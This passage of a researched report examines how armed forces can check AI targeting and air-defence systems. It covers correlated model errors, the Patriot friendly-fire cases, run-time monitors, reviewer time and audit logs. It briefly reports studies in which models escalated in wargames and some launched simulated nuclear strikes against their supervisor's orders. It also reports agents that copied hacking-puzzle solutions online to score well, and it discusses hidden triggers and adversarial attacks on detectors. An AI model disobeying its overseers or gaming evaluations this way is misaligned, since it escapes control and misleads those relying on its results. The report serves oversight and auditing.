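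US forces balance speed against false reports differently for different missiles. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction that may since have changed. For an attack on North America, the instruction calls for unambiguous warning and relies on detection by both infrared and radar. For shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders accept more false reports in return for faster warning. That seems reasonable if a false report mostly sends soldiers to a shelter, but much less reasonable if it triggers a strike.

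The same instruction rates a type of sensor "green" when it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat might come. So up to a quarter of that area may lack one of the two kinds of confirmation even at the top rating. Hayes also points out that the same satellites serve both warning systems, so one fault could affect both.

In June 1980, officers quickly recognised the false data, but there was some confusion afterwards. Senators Hart and Goldwater worried about this confusion and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

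### Programs written apart

Aircraft makers and railways have long used a similar idea, called N-version programming, to guard against software faults. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing software more cheaply by running two versions on a huge number of cases and treating every answer they agreed on as correct. An auditor who accepts a target because two models agree on it makes the same assumption.

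Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave students at two American universities a specification for a simple anti-missile program that had to read radar reflections, decide whether they came from a threat, and if so order the launch of an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work together. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

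Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs that had passed acceptance testing on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another version that had already undergone several million tests. Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But they failed together substantially more often than independence would predict, and in some cases eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed as often as those figures allow, the chance of eight programs failing together on any of the million cases would have been less than one in ten billion if their failures were independent.

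The programmers were students, and most had only a few months of work experience. Professionals might have made fewer mistakes, though not necessarily more varied ones. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Knight and Leveson also cite a report of common faults in about half of the European systems that used redundant software in practice.

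Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose version would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate of a typical version, p. Two versions picked at random both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so overall

share on which both fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

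Unless every input is equally hard, versions built by separate teams will fail together more often than chance predicts, even if the teams have never met. Suppose each version has a 50 percent chance of failing on each of the hardest 1 percent of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on an average of 0.5 percent of inputs. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025 percent of inputs, but they do so on 0.25 percent, a hundred times as many. The correlation between their failures is about 0.5.

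Adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable on inputs that most versions get wrong. If 60 percent of versions fail on an input, a majority of three is wrong 65 percent of the time, and the error rate approaches 100 percent as more versions vote. Most image detectors may miss a tank under a good camouflage net. If five detectors all report an empty field, they may share the same weakness, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

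*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If an army sends the same audit findings to two suppliers, both detectors should improve, but the errors that remain will increasingly be ones the audit missed in both.

### When one language model checks another

The cost of writing several versions of a program used to limit N-version programming. Language models now write code so cheaply that people have begun experimenting with it again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Having a second language model review the first one's target list or intelligence summary is just as cheap, but two studies from 2025 suggest that the second model will share many of the first one's mistakes.

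Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed.

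Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. In simplified form, their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two models of that accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. They found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it, even after allowing for how accurate those models are.

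Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they should agree on about 65 percent of questions, and 2 percent of the answers they agree on will be wrong. Suppose instead that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and that they choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both err. They then agree on 79 percent of questions, which gives a similarity of 0.4, and 9 percent of the agreed answers are wrong. An analyst would see more agreement in the second case and might well trust the agreed answers more.

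The second model is still worth having, because comparing the two would expose almost two-thirds of the first model's errors for very little money. But marking the remaining answers as verified would be a mistake, because they would still contain the rest of those errors.

These studies used exam questions and job applications, and much stronger models have come out since. Errors in the answer key can also explain some of the similarity. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer, and the test will count it as a shared mistake. As models improve, errors in the key will make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes. But military records also contain errors, such as the outdated entry for the Minab school, and two models that read the same wrong entry will agree.

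Having eight approved suppliers of advanced models protects the Pentagon if one withdraws, but it doesn't give commanders eight independent opinions. If every pair of models had an error correlation of 0.5, averaging all eight answers would reduce error only as much as averaging about 1.8 independent answers (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5)). At that correlation, adding more suppliers could never raise the figure above 2. The 0.5 is an assumption, because nobody has published a correlation for military tasks. A force with two or three suppliers could be even worse off, particularly if two of its products run on the same model without the users knowing.

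Richard and colleagues note that AI agents select their own sources. This adds another difficulty, because two agents from rival companies may both retrieve the same outdated report.

### Models that agree with themselves

Questions about what to do in a crisis seldom have a known correct answer, so some researchers test whether a model at least gives the same advice twice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five models respond to a wargame in their own words. They measured how much the answers differed using a metric based on BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning. Each model's answers differed in substance, and some recommended courses of action with almost nothing in common. The inconsistency remained when the researchers hid the names of the countries.

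Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the models' advice even when the random choice of words that normally makes their answers vary was turned off. For most of the models, rewording could have a larger effect than this randomness. A staff officer could therefore get a different plan by phrasing the same question differently, without ever finding out.

A commander has good reason to slow down when a model's advice is inconsistent, but consistent advice is much weaker evidence that a plan is right. If a model is wrong about a certain kind of case in 9 runs out of 10, an officer who asks five times and takes the majority answer will get a wrong answer 99 percent of the time. If the model is wrong in only 1 run out of 10, the majority will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Repeating the question filters out occasional errors but makes a frequent error even more likely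 to be the final answer, and the officer may see five matching answers in either case.

Different models can share a fixed tendency too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models played the decision-makers of different nations. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model generated the consequences. All the models showed statistically significant escalation early on, which was sometimes sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

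Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025, and giving the models more capacity to reason did not eliminate it. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Those models are now old, and a simulation can't establish how often today's models would do the same in a headquarters. Escalation is also hard to score because it can be the right choice. Still, a commander who polled Rivera's five models for a second opinion would have found that all five shared an early tendency to escalate.

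### Which checks are most independent

The table ranks common cross-checks from most to least independent. The ranking is rough and based on what each check shares with the original output, because nobody has measured all of them on the same military cases.

| Cross-check | What it shares with the original |
|---|---|
| A visit to the site by people who have not seen the output | The definition of what counts as a target |
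| A different kind of sensor with its own path to the user | Any deception designed to fool both sensors |
| A different kind of sensor that feeds the same software | Faults in that software |
| The same kind of sensor from another angle | Weather or camouflage that defeats that kind of sensor |
| Another supplier's model using the same image or text | The input, and probably much of the training data |
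| The same model with a new prompt or another run | The input and everything the model has learned wrongly |
| A second database that copied its entry from the first | The original observation, including its age |

A human analyst can fall almost anywhere on this list, depending on what evidence they use and whether they have already seen the system's answer.

Which cross-check is most useful can depend on the fault. In June 1980, the fault was in NORAD's communications equipment, so checking the same satellite's data through a different cable was enough. The record on the Minab school was out of date, so a new photograph from the same kind of camera would have been more useful than an exotic sensor. An enemy can also change which check is most useful. A heater inside a dummy tank may let it fool a thermal camera as well as an ordinary one, and a metal reflector may add a convincing radar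 echo. If an army always uses the same pair of sensors, its enemy can design decoys to fool both.

### Measuring shared errors on military data

To measure the correlation between two checkers' misses, an armed force could collect 1,000 known errors by a targeting system, partly from past audits and partly from planted cases. Each checker would review all of them without seeing the other's answers. If each missed 5 percent independently, the testers would expect two or three errors that both missed. At a correlation of 0.5, they would expect about 26, so they could distinguish the two cases even with a modest trial.

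The testers should report results separately for different conditions. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture a pattern that probably varies from input to input. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 errors happened over snow, and each checker misses 32 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest, or 5 percent overall. Even if the checkers are independent within each condition, about 11 errors will get past both of them, roughly four times the 2.5 expected from the overall rates. Nearly all of those will be over snow. The commander could then require a different kind of sensor over snow and keep the cheaper check elsewhere.

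The trial should also include a team that tries to fool both checkers at once, since an enemy would. If the checkers still missed the same errors only about as often as they would if they failed independently, a force that fields models quickly could reasonably use cross-checks to catch many of the models' errors. If shared misses rose sharply, agreement between the checkers would be least reliable against a deceptive enemy, which is when commanders would most want to rely on it.

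Testers could give the same planted out-of-date records to language models from all of the Pentagon's suppliers and count the false entries that every model accepted. They should also record whether the models gave the same wrong reason, which would point to a shared source of error.

For target lists, the most useful measurement may be how many separate observations support each target and how old those observations are. Auditors could measure this without using a model, by taking a random sample of targets that several sources had supposedly confirmed and tracing each source back to the original observation. If many of the targets each rested on a single old photograph, new photographs would help verify them more than another supplier's model would.

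## Whether a check can stop an action in time

An audit finding prevents nothing until someone acts on it, and how fast they must act depends on what they want to stop. Blocking a single shot requires a decision within seconds. Suspending a system that keeps making the same mistake can take hours, as when the commander in the invented example bans use of the detector over snow on the day the auditor reports. Correcting the fault takes weeks at best, because somebody has to change the software, the training or the rules and test the change. The US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries had trouble on all three time scales in 2003, when they shot down two friendly aircraft in the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq.

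### Two aircraft in eleven days

A Patriot crew can run the system in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working with air defences. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where many friendly aircraft fly.

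On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the causes. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have covered only the known Iraqi threat. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, but the Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and did not answer. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it was relaying messages by radio through a neighbouring battery.

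The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But they had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so they fired, killing both airmen. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, so an audit that checked only whether crews obeyed the rules would have passed them.

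Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was meant to allow a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired at once. By Hawley's account, the interceptor's seeker searched for the non-existent missile and found a US Navy F-18, which the interceptor destroyed, killing the pilot.

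An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) partly supports him. It uses the Patriot shootings as one of four cases for its theory that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. In another case, the 2017 collision of the USS McCain, the US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

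The Defense Science Board (2005) still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and one probably so. Including the two friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down, 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 percent, killed friendly crew. Yet the coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 flights. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of engagements.

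### Eleven years of warning

Hawley's early studies found that Patriot's automatic rules handled ambiguous situations too poorly for use against ordinary aircraft. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The 1991 Gulf War changed that, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army left the war very confident in the system.

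In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode. Later operational tests produced some of the kinds of incident he feared, while the Army cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers. After the 2003 shootings, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This account is Hawley's own, and nobody has counted the warnings from those years that did not come true. But the Defense Science Board independently reports that the encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

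The Army had plenty of time to act on these findings, but apparently no one was obliged to respond to them. A simple remedy is to assign each audit finding to a person who must, by a set date, fix the fault, restrict the system or sign a statement accepting the risk.

Fixing the problems after the shootings was also slow. In late 2004 the U.S. Army reported improvements to Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. The Army also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

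The problem extends beyond Patriot and the Army. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw the danger too late to use "bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. The Navy blamed the incident on a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that too few people spoke up firmly against a mistaken decision.

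### A monitor that takes the controls

A run-time monitor is a separate component that checks each proposed action against fixed limits and can overrule the main system. Fighter aircraft already carry one. The US Air Force began fitting automatic ground-collision avoidance to its F-16s in 2014, because pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns or misjudge a dive. It works roughly like this:

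1. The computer compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain heights.
2. Many times a second, it calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment.
3. If this escape path clears the ground by a set margin, the computer does nothing.
4. If the escape path is about to touch the margin, the computer takes the controls and flies it.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets the controls back.

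Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. It loses 125 metres in the one second it takes to roll upright, then about another 210 in a 5 g pull-up. With a margin of 50 metres, the computer must act at 385 metres, about three seconds before impact. If it acted earlier, it would interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose, and they would switch it off.

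The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends the same design for testing autonomous systems. It describes a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with authority to steer the system into a fail-safe condition. Because the wrapper checks only what the software proposes to do, the software can use any algorithm. That would help a force that replaces its models within 30 days of release, because auditors could examine a small, simple wrapper thoroughly and most of their work would still be valid after the contractor installed a new model.

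The same guidebook lists drawbacks: a monitor makes the system more complex, uses computing power and needs verification of its own. The hardest part is defining the boundary between safe and unsafe when it depends on many variables, and then checking it in real time. A monitor also depends on its inputs. If the terrain map leaves out a new radio mast, the computer could fly the aircraft into the mast while still calculating a safe margin.

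"Do not hit the ground" is an unusually easy limit to specify. The ground hardly moves, a map can store its height at every point, and the computer can measure its distance. Climbing is also nearly always safe.

The rule "attack only lawful targets" has none of these advantages. Whether a building is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what, which can change overnight without changing its appearance. A monitor has no distance to measure, so it cannot detect that a strike is getting close to unlawful. The law also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and no instrument measures military advantage. Holding fire may also get someone killed, unlike climbing.

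Engineers can still turn some parts of the rule into limits. A monitor could block any strike outside a marked area, within 200 metres of a listed hospital, or on a target whose record nobody has verified in the past 90 days. The 90-day limit might have stopped the strike on the school in Minab if the date on the record was accurate. The Pentagon's software reportedly only displayed a warning, but a monitor would require staff to verify the record again or get a signed override, and auditors could then count the overrides.

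A limit might also have saved the Tornado, which was following the published height and speed for its return to base. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, and a monitor could block fire into one. But an enemy who learned a corridor's location could send a missile through it.

### How well people catch the machine's mistakes

Where no limit fits, armed forces rely on a person to decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said during the Iran campaign that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop. He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

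*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people give up their own judgement on a simple military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most of these rounds they then received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

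People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice would have contradicted about half of the first answers, and people would have changed their answer in nearly half of those cases. They changed more often in the harder rounds, and slightly more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence.

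The experiment doesn't measure how often soldiers would approve a wrong target. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, and the participants had good reason to doubt their own answers. They averaged 2.65 correct out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior staff who identify aircraft. That is doubtful for a crew with months of training, though the Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust the machine.

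In a newer experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people check facts online with the help of AI predictions. On the whole, people gave the predictions too little attention, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that setting was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's predictions.

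That policy would be a bad one to copy for targeting without first checking whether the confidence scores are reliable. Applied to the US Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program of 2021, it would have removed people from the cases where they were needed. If reviewers check less carefully when the AI is confident, they are also most likely to miss its confident errors.

Air-defence crews have a different difficulty, because most of the time nothing happens. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then stepping in at the right moment. He considers an automated system with a badly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

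### Eighty-six seconds

US forces reportedly struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. If one team had to review them all in that time, it would have about 86 seconds for each. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven for a rate of 5,000 targets a day, which would leave 17 seconds for each, though that is the program's capacity and not a count from Iran. The pace over the whole campaign was slower. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense, or about 342 a day.

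More teams working in parallel multiply the time available:

| Teams on duty at any moment | 342 targets a day | 1,000 a day | 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 3.5 hours | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |

With three people to a team and two shifts a day, keeping 50 teams on duty takes 300 people. An army can supply that many people, but AI targeting is attractive partly because it needs fewer staff. If the 20-person cell from the US Army's exercises did nothing but review, it could keep about three teams on duty and spend four minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a day. A cell of 2,000, like the one from 2003, could spend eight hours on each.

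Adding teams doesn't help if the same commander or lawyer must still sign off on every target, because that person still has only 86 seconds for each. Even that overstates the time available, because targets arrive unevenly. Suppose reviews take 80 seconds on average and a target arrives every 86 seconds on average, with both times varying at random. By the standard formula for such a queue, targets wait about 18 minutes on average before their review begins. If some targets are mobile launchers that may drive away, the reviewer will be under pressure to work faster.

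None of this shows how long anyone spent reviewing a target in Iran. Staff had chosen and checked many of the targets before the war, and an officer confirming an earlier review needs less time than one starting from scratch. Earlier checking did not protect the school in Minab, which was reportedly on a list of verified targets. The most specific public figure comes from Gaza, where an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

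*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that precise identification is worthless if the volume and speed of targeting leave no time to catch errors. The paper is right that formal power to veto a target means little to someone who has no time to find a reason to use it. But precision still has value without review, since a more accurate target list produces fewer wrong strikes.

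### What it takes to halt a system

A system's users need to agree beforehand on a threshold for suspending it, or they can explain away each error as an exception. The threshold might be a sequential test score of 20 for a detector, or a single confirmed track of a nonexistent object for an air-defence battery.

In May 2010, trading algorithms helped to push the Dow Jones index down by 9 percent within minutes, and stock exchanges then introduced automatic pauses for individual stocks. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes that AI systems on all sides of a war similarly pause or reduce their attacks, while continuing surveillance, if the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon grows too quickly. The essay concedes that no one can halt a war the way an exchange can halt trading, and that an attacker might gain ground while staying below the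 threshold. An army could still set such a limit on its own systems without a treaty, and keeping the sensors running is a good idea because commanders need them to decide when to resume.

An army should also name a person and a deputy for every hour of the day who can order a halt without asking the officers who want to keep using the system. Both must know exactly what each command does. The officer in the F-18 case had the authority to hold fire and was trying to use it carefully, but didn't know or had forgotten that "ready" meant "fire". Crews therefore need to practise resuming as well as halting.

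The halted system must also fall back to a safe state. Standby was not safe, because it left a battery in automatic mode and one routine order away from a launch. Semi-automatic mode would have required a separate authorisation for each shot. But Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too fast and complex for that, and operators facing many missiles at once could be overwhelmed.

After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Since missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain permission, Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat. The decision did no harm because no more Iraqi missiles came.

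Suppose a radar track is either a ballistic missile that will kill 28 people, as the Scud at Dhahran did in 1991, or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. If only lives count and the interceptor always hits, firing saves more lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile is above 2 in 30, or about 7 percent. A commander who shuts down a defensive system after one terrible mistake may therefore cause more deaths than the system would have. Waiting 20 seconds for another radar's data often risks far fewer lives than either firing at once or shutting down.

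The commander can also halt part of a system. After the Tornado was shot down, batteries could have kept automatic mode for ballistic missiles and required authorisation to fire on anything classed as an anti-radiation missile. That would have guarded against a similar shooting, but it would not have saved the F-18, because the false track in that case appeared as a ballistic missile. Halting software that recommends buildings to attack is usually much less dangerous, since most buildings will still be there the next day.

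### Timing the checks

An armed force could run an exercise to measure how well its human reviewers stop wrong targets in the time they have. Teams would review 200 recommended targets, 20 of them deliberately wrong, with either 17 seconds, 86 seconds or 15 minutes for each. Testers would count the wrong targets each team stopped and the right ones it rejected. They could also vary the quality of the first three recommendations and the burden of the task, as *Bias in the loop* did in an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. A reviewer who sees three good recommendations first may stop looking for bad ones.

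Testers need to run unannounced drills of the halt procedure. They would push a system over the threshold that triggers a halt, at three in the morning for instance, and measure the time until the last affected action stopped. For air defence, they would also send simulated missiles during the halt and count how many got through. A commander could then compare the drill times with the time between a typical error and its consequences to learn which errors only a run-time monitor could stop.

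Maven may already have recorded when an officer opened each target's file in the Iran campaign and when the officer approved the target. If so, the Pentagon could work out how long people spent on the first 1,000 targets. It should also count how many they rejected. Very few rejections could mean that the recommendations were excellent or that reviewers were approving them with little scrutiny, and an auditor could find out which by investigating a random sample of the approved targets.

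## What auditors need to see

Maven's time stamps could show how long officers spent on each target in Iran, but only to an auditor with permission to read them. An auditor may also need to see the images a contractor used to train its model, or to interview the officer who dismissed a warning.

Take the army's vehicle detector, which mistook farm trucks for military vehicles over snow. Five kinds of access would each support a different finding about it:

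| What the auditor can examine | What they could find | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, for pictures the auditor supplies | The detector marks farm trucks in snow | How often crews fly over snow, and what they do with the boxes |
| Operating logs | Analysts accepted 3 of 18 wrong boxes, and a crew followed a farmer | Why snow confuses the detector |
| Training and test data | The contractor used only summer pictures, so other winter errors are likely | How the model handles pictures nobody has tried |
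| Model internals | Which small changes to a picture make a tank disappear | Whether such changes occur in the field |
| People and procedures | Nobody told the analysts to distrust boxes over snow | How accurate the model is |

Plenty of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, an auditor with a complete copy of the model but no logs would not find out about the farmer.

### Why querying a model is not enough

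Outside auditors of advanced models have mostly had "black-box" access, meaning they can only send inputs and read the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this misses too much. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they mostly find the failures they thought to look for. If a filter sits between the user and the model, auditors can't study the two separately. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

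"White-box" access includes a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the calculations inside it. Suppose an auditor wants to know how small a change to a picture will make a detector overlook a tank. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. With the weights, the auditor can use one backward pass through the model to find how each number affects the detector's score for the tank, shift them all slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeat. The simplest method for an auditor who can only query the model is to change one number at a time, which takes 150,528 queries per step, or more than four hours at ten queries a second. Quicker methods exist, such as working out the attack on a similar public model first, but they are less reliable, so a detector that withstands them may still fail against the white-box attack.

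Hidden triggers are even harder to find by testing a model's responses. If one test picture in a million contains the painted symbol that sets off a tampered model, an auditor who tries 10,000 pictures has a 1 percent chance of showing the model that symbol. White-box access gives the auditor other ways to search, though none is certain to succeed. It also allows fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that can bring out harmful abilities a model has but normally doesn't display.

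Casper and colleagues add a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. For example, an auditor who learns that all the training images were taken in summer knows to test the system on snowy scenes first.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of querying. The outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves, and querying carries fewer risks than deeper access. But the paper calls black-box access the minimum and leaves open when an audit needs more, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Queries are good enough to estimate an error rate on a known kind of picture, but they are a poor way to rule out rare or deliberately hidden faults.

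An army that obtains a model's weights should not expect to be able to use them to explain a particular strike. DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) still lists finding the causes of a model's behaviour as a research challenge, whether by examining the model's internals or by studying it from the outside.

### Levels of assurance, and how long they last

An audit report should state how much the auditor saw, because "we found no problems" means little after three weeks of queries and a good deal after three years inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels for audits of leading AI companies:

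| Level | Time and access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, a few internal documents | Differences between the documents and actual practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; some model internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
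| 3 | Years; full access to models, training data and safety-related messages | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million a year |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

They consider level 1 the best that auditors had achieved by January 2026, recommend level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies, and judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The cost estimates are loose, but a $1 million audit would add only half a percent to one of the Pentagon's $200 million AI contracts.

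The levels were designed for companies, and a good result may not carry over to military systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess a system correctly and still misjudge the risk, for example by testing a company's public model when the danger lies in a version made for one customer. Anthropic has provided custom models to national security customers, and Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon has begun to deploy military-tuned models. The same model can also behave differently when its instructions, filters, databases or tools change. A clean audit of a public chatbot therefore leaves the version inside a targeting system largely untested.

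Brundage and colleagues want checks to be more frequent for things that change faster. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's procedures for handling incidents, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious accident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor changes in settings and behaviour. Auditors would list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when any of them changed.

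The finding about the army's detector might hold only for one software version and one type of camera, over bare ground. It would lapse as soon as the contractor shipped an update, and the commander would have to decide whether to keep flying before anyone had tested the new version. The auditors' findings about the staff and their procedures would stay useful for longer.

### What a log should hold

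Logs are the most useful of the five kinds of access for investigating a particular unintended action. Each entry needs at least six things, and every omission blocks a finding:

| Entry | What an auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| The input: image, prompt, and any documents the system retrieved | Whether the system misread good data or correctly read bad data |
| Software and model version, with settings | Whether an update caused the errors |
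| The output, including its place in any ranking | Whether the system proposed a target or a person added it |
| The confidence score | Whether "90 percent" means right nine times in ten |
| The operator's action, and when they saw the output and acted | Whether anyone had time to check |
| What turned out to be there | How often the system is wrong |

The dispute over Maven's role at Minab is largely about the third row. A log of every list that included the school, and its position on each, could settle the dispute.

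The last entry is the hardest to fill because the information arrives weeks later, usually from another organisation. The army has to give every output a number and include that number in the strike report and the damage assessment. Otherwise, an auditor may have the output and both reports but be unable to match them.

Some buyers already ask for part of this. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, sought software to combine data on missile and space threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* asks for confidence scores, the origin of the data, documentation of the models and their training and test data, and storage over several years for analysis after an event. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. At the stated normal rate of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, a year of data comes to between 10 and 16 terabytes,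 which fits on one large hard drive. (Drone video would take far more.)

For AI agents, the log should also include every step the agent takes. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, read transcripts of agents attempting hacking puzzles and found that some had looked up the solutions online. Those puzzles were still scored as solved. A military agent could similarly score well in a test by copying last month's target list, but in real use it would pass on every outdated entry.

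A unit that can edit its log can delete embarrassing entries. To make such changes detectable, software can compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry together with the previous entry's hash, so that altering one entry changes every hash after it. If the auditor receives the latest hash each night, nobody can later change that day's entries without the auditor noticing. This doesn't detect entries that were false when they were written.

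### What suppliers can see on classified networks

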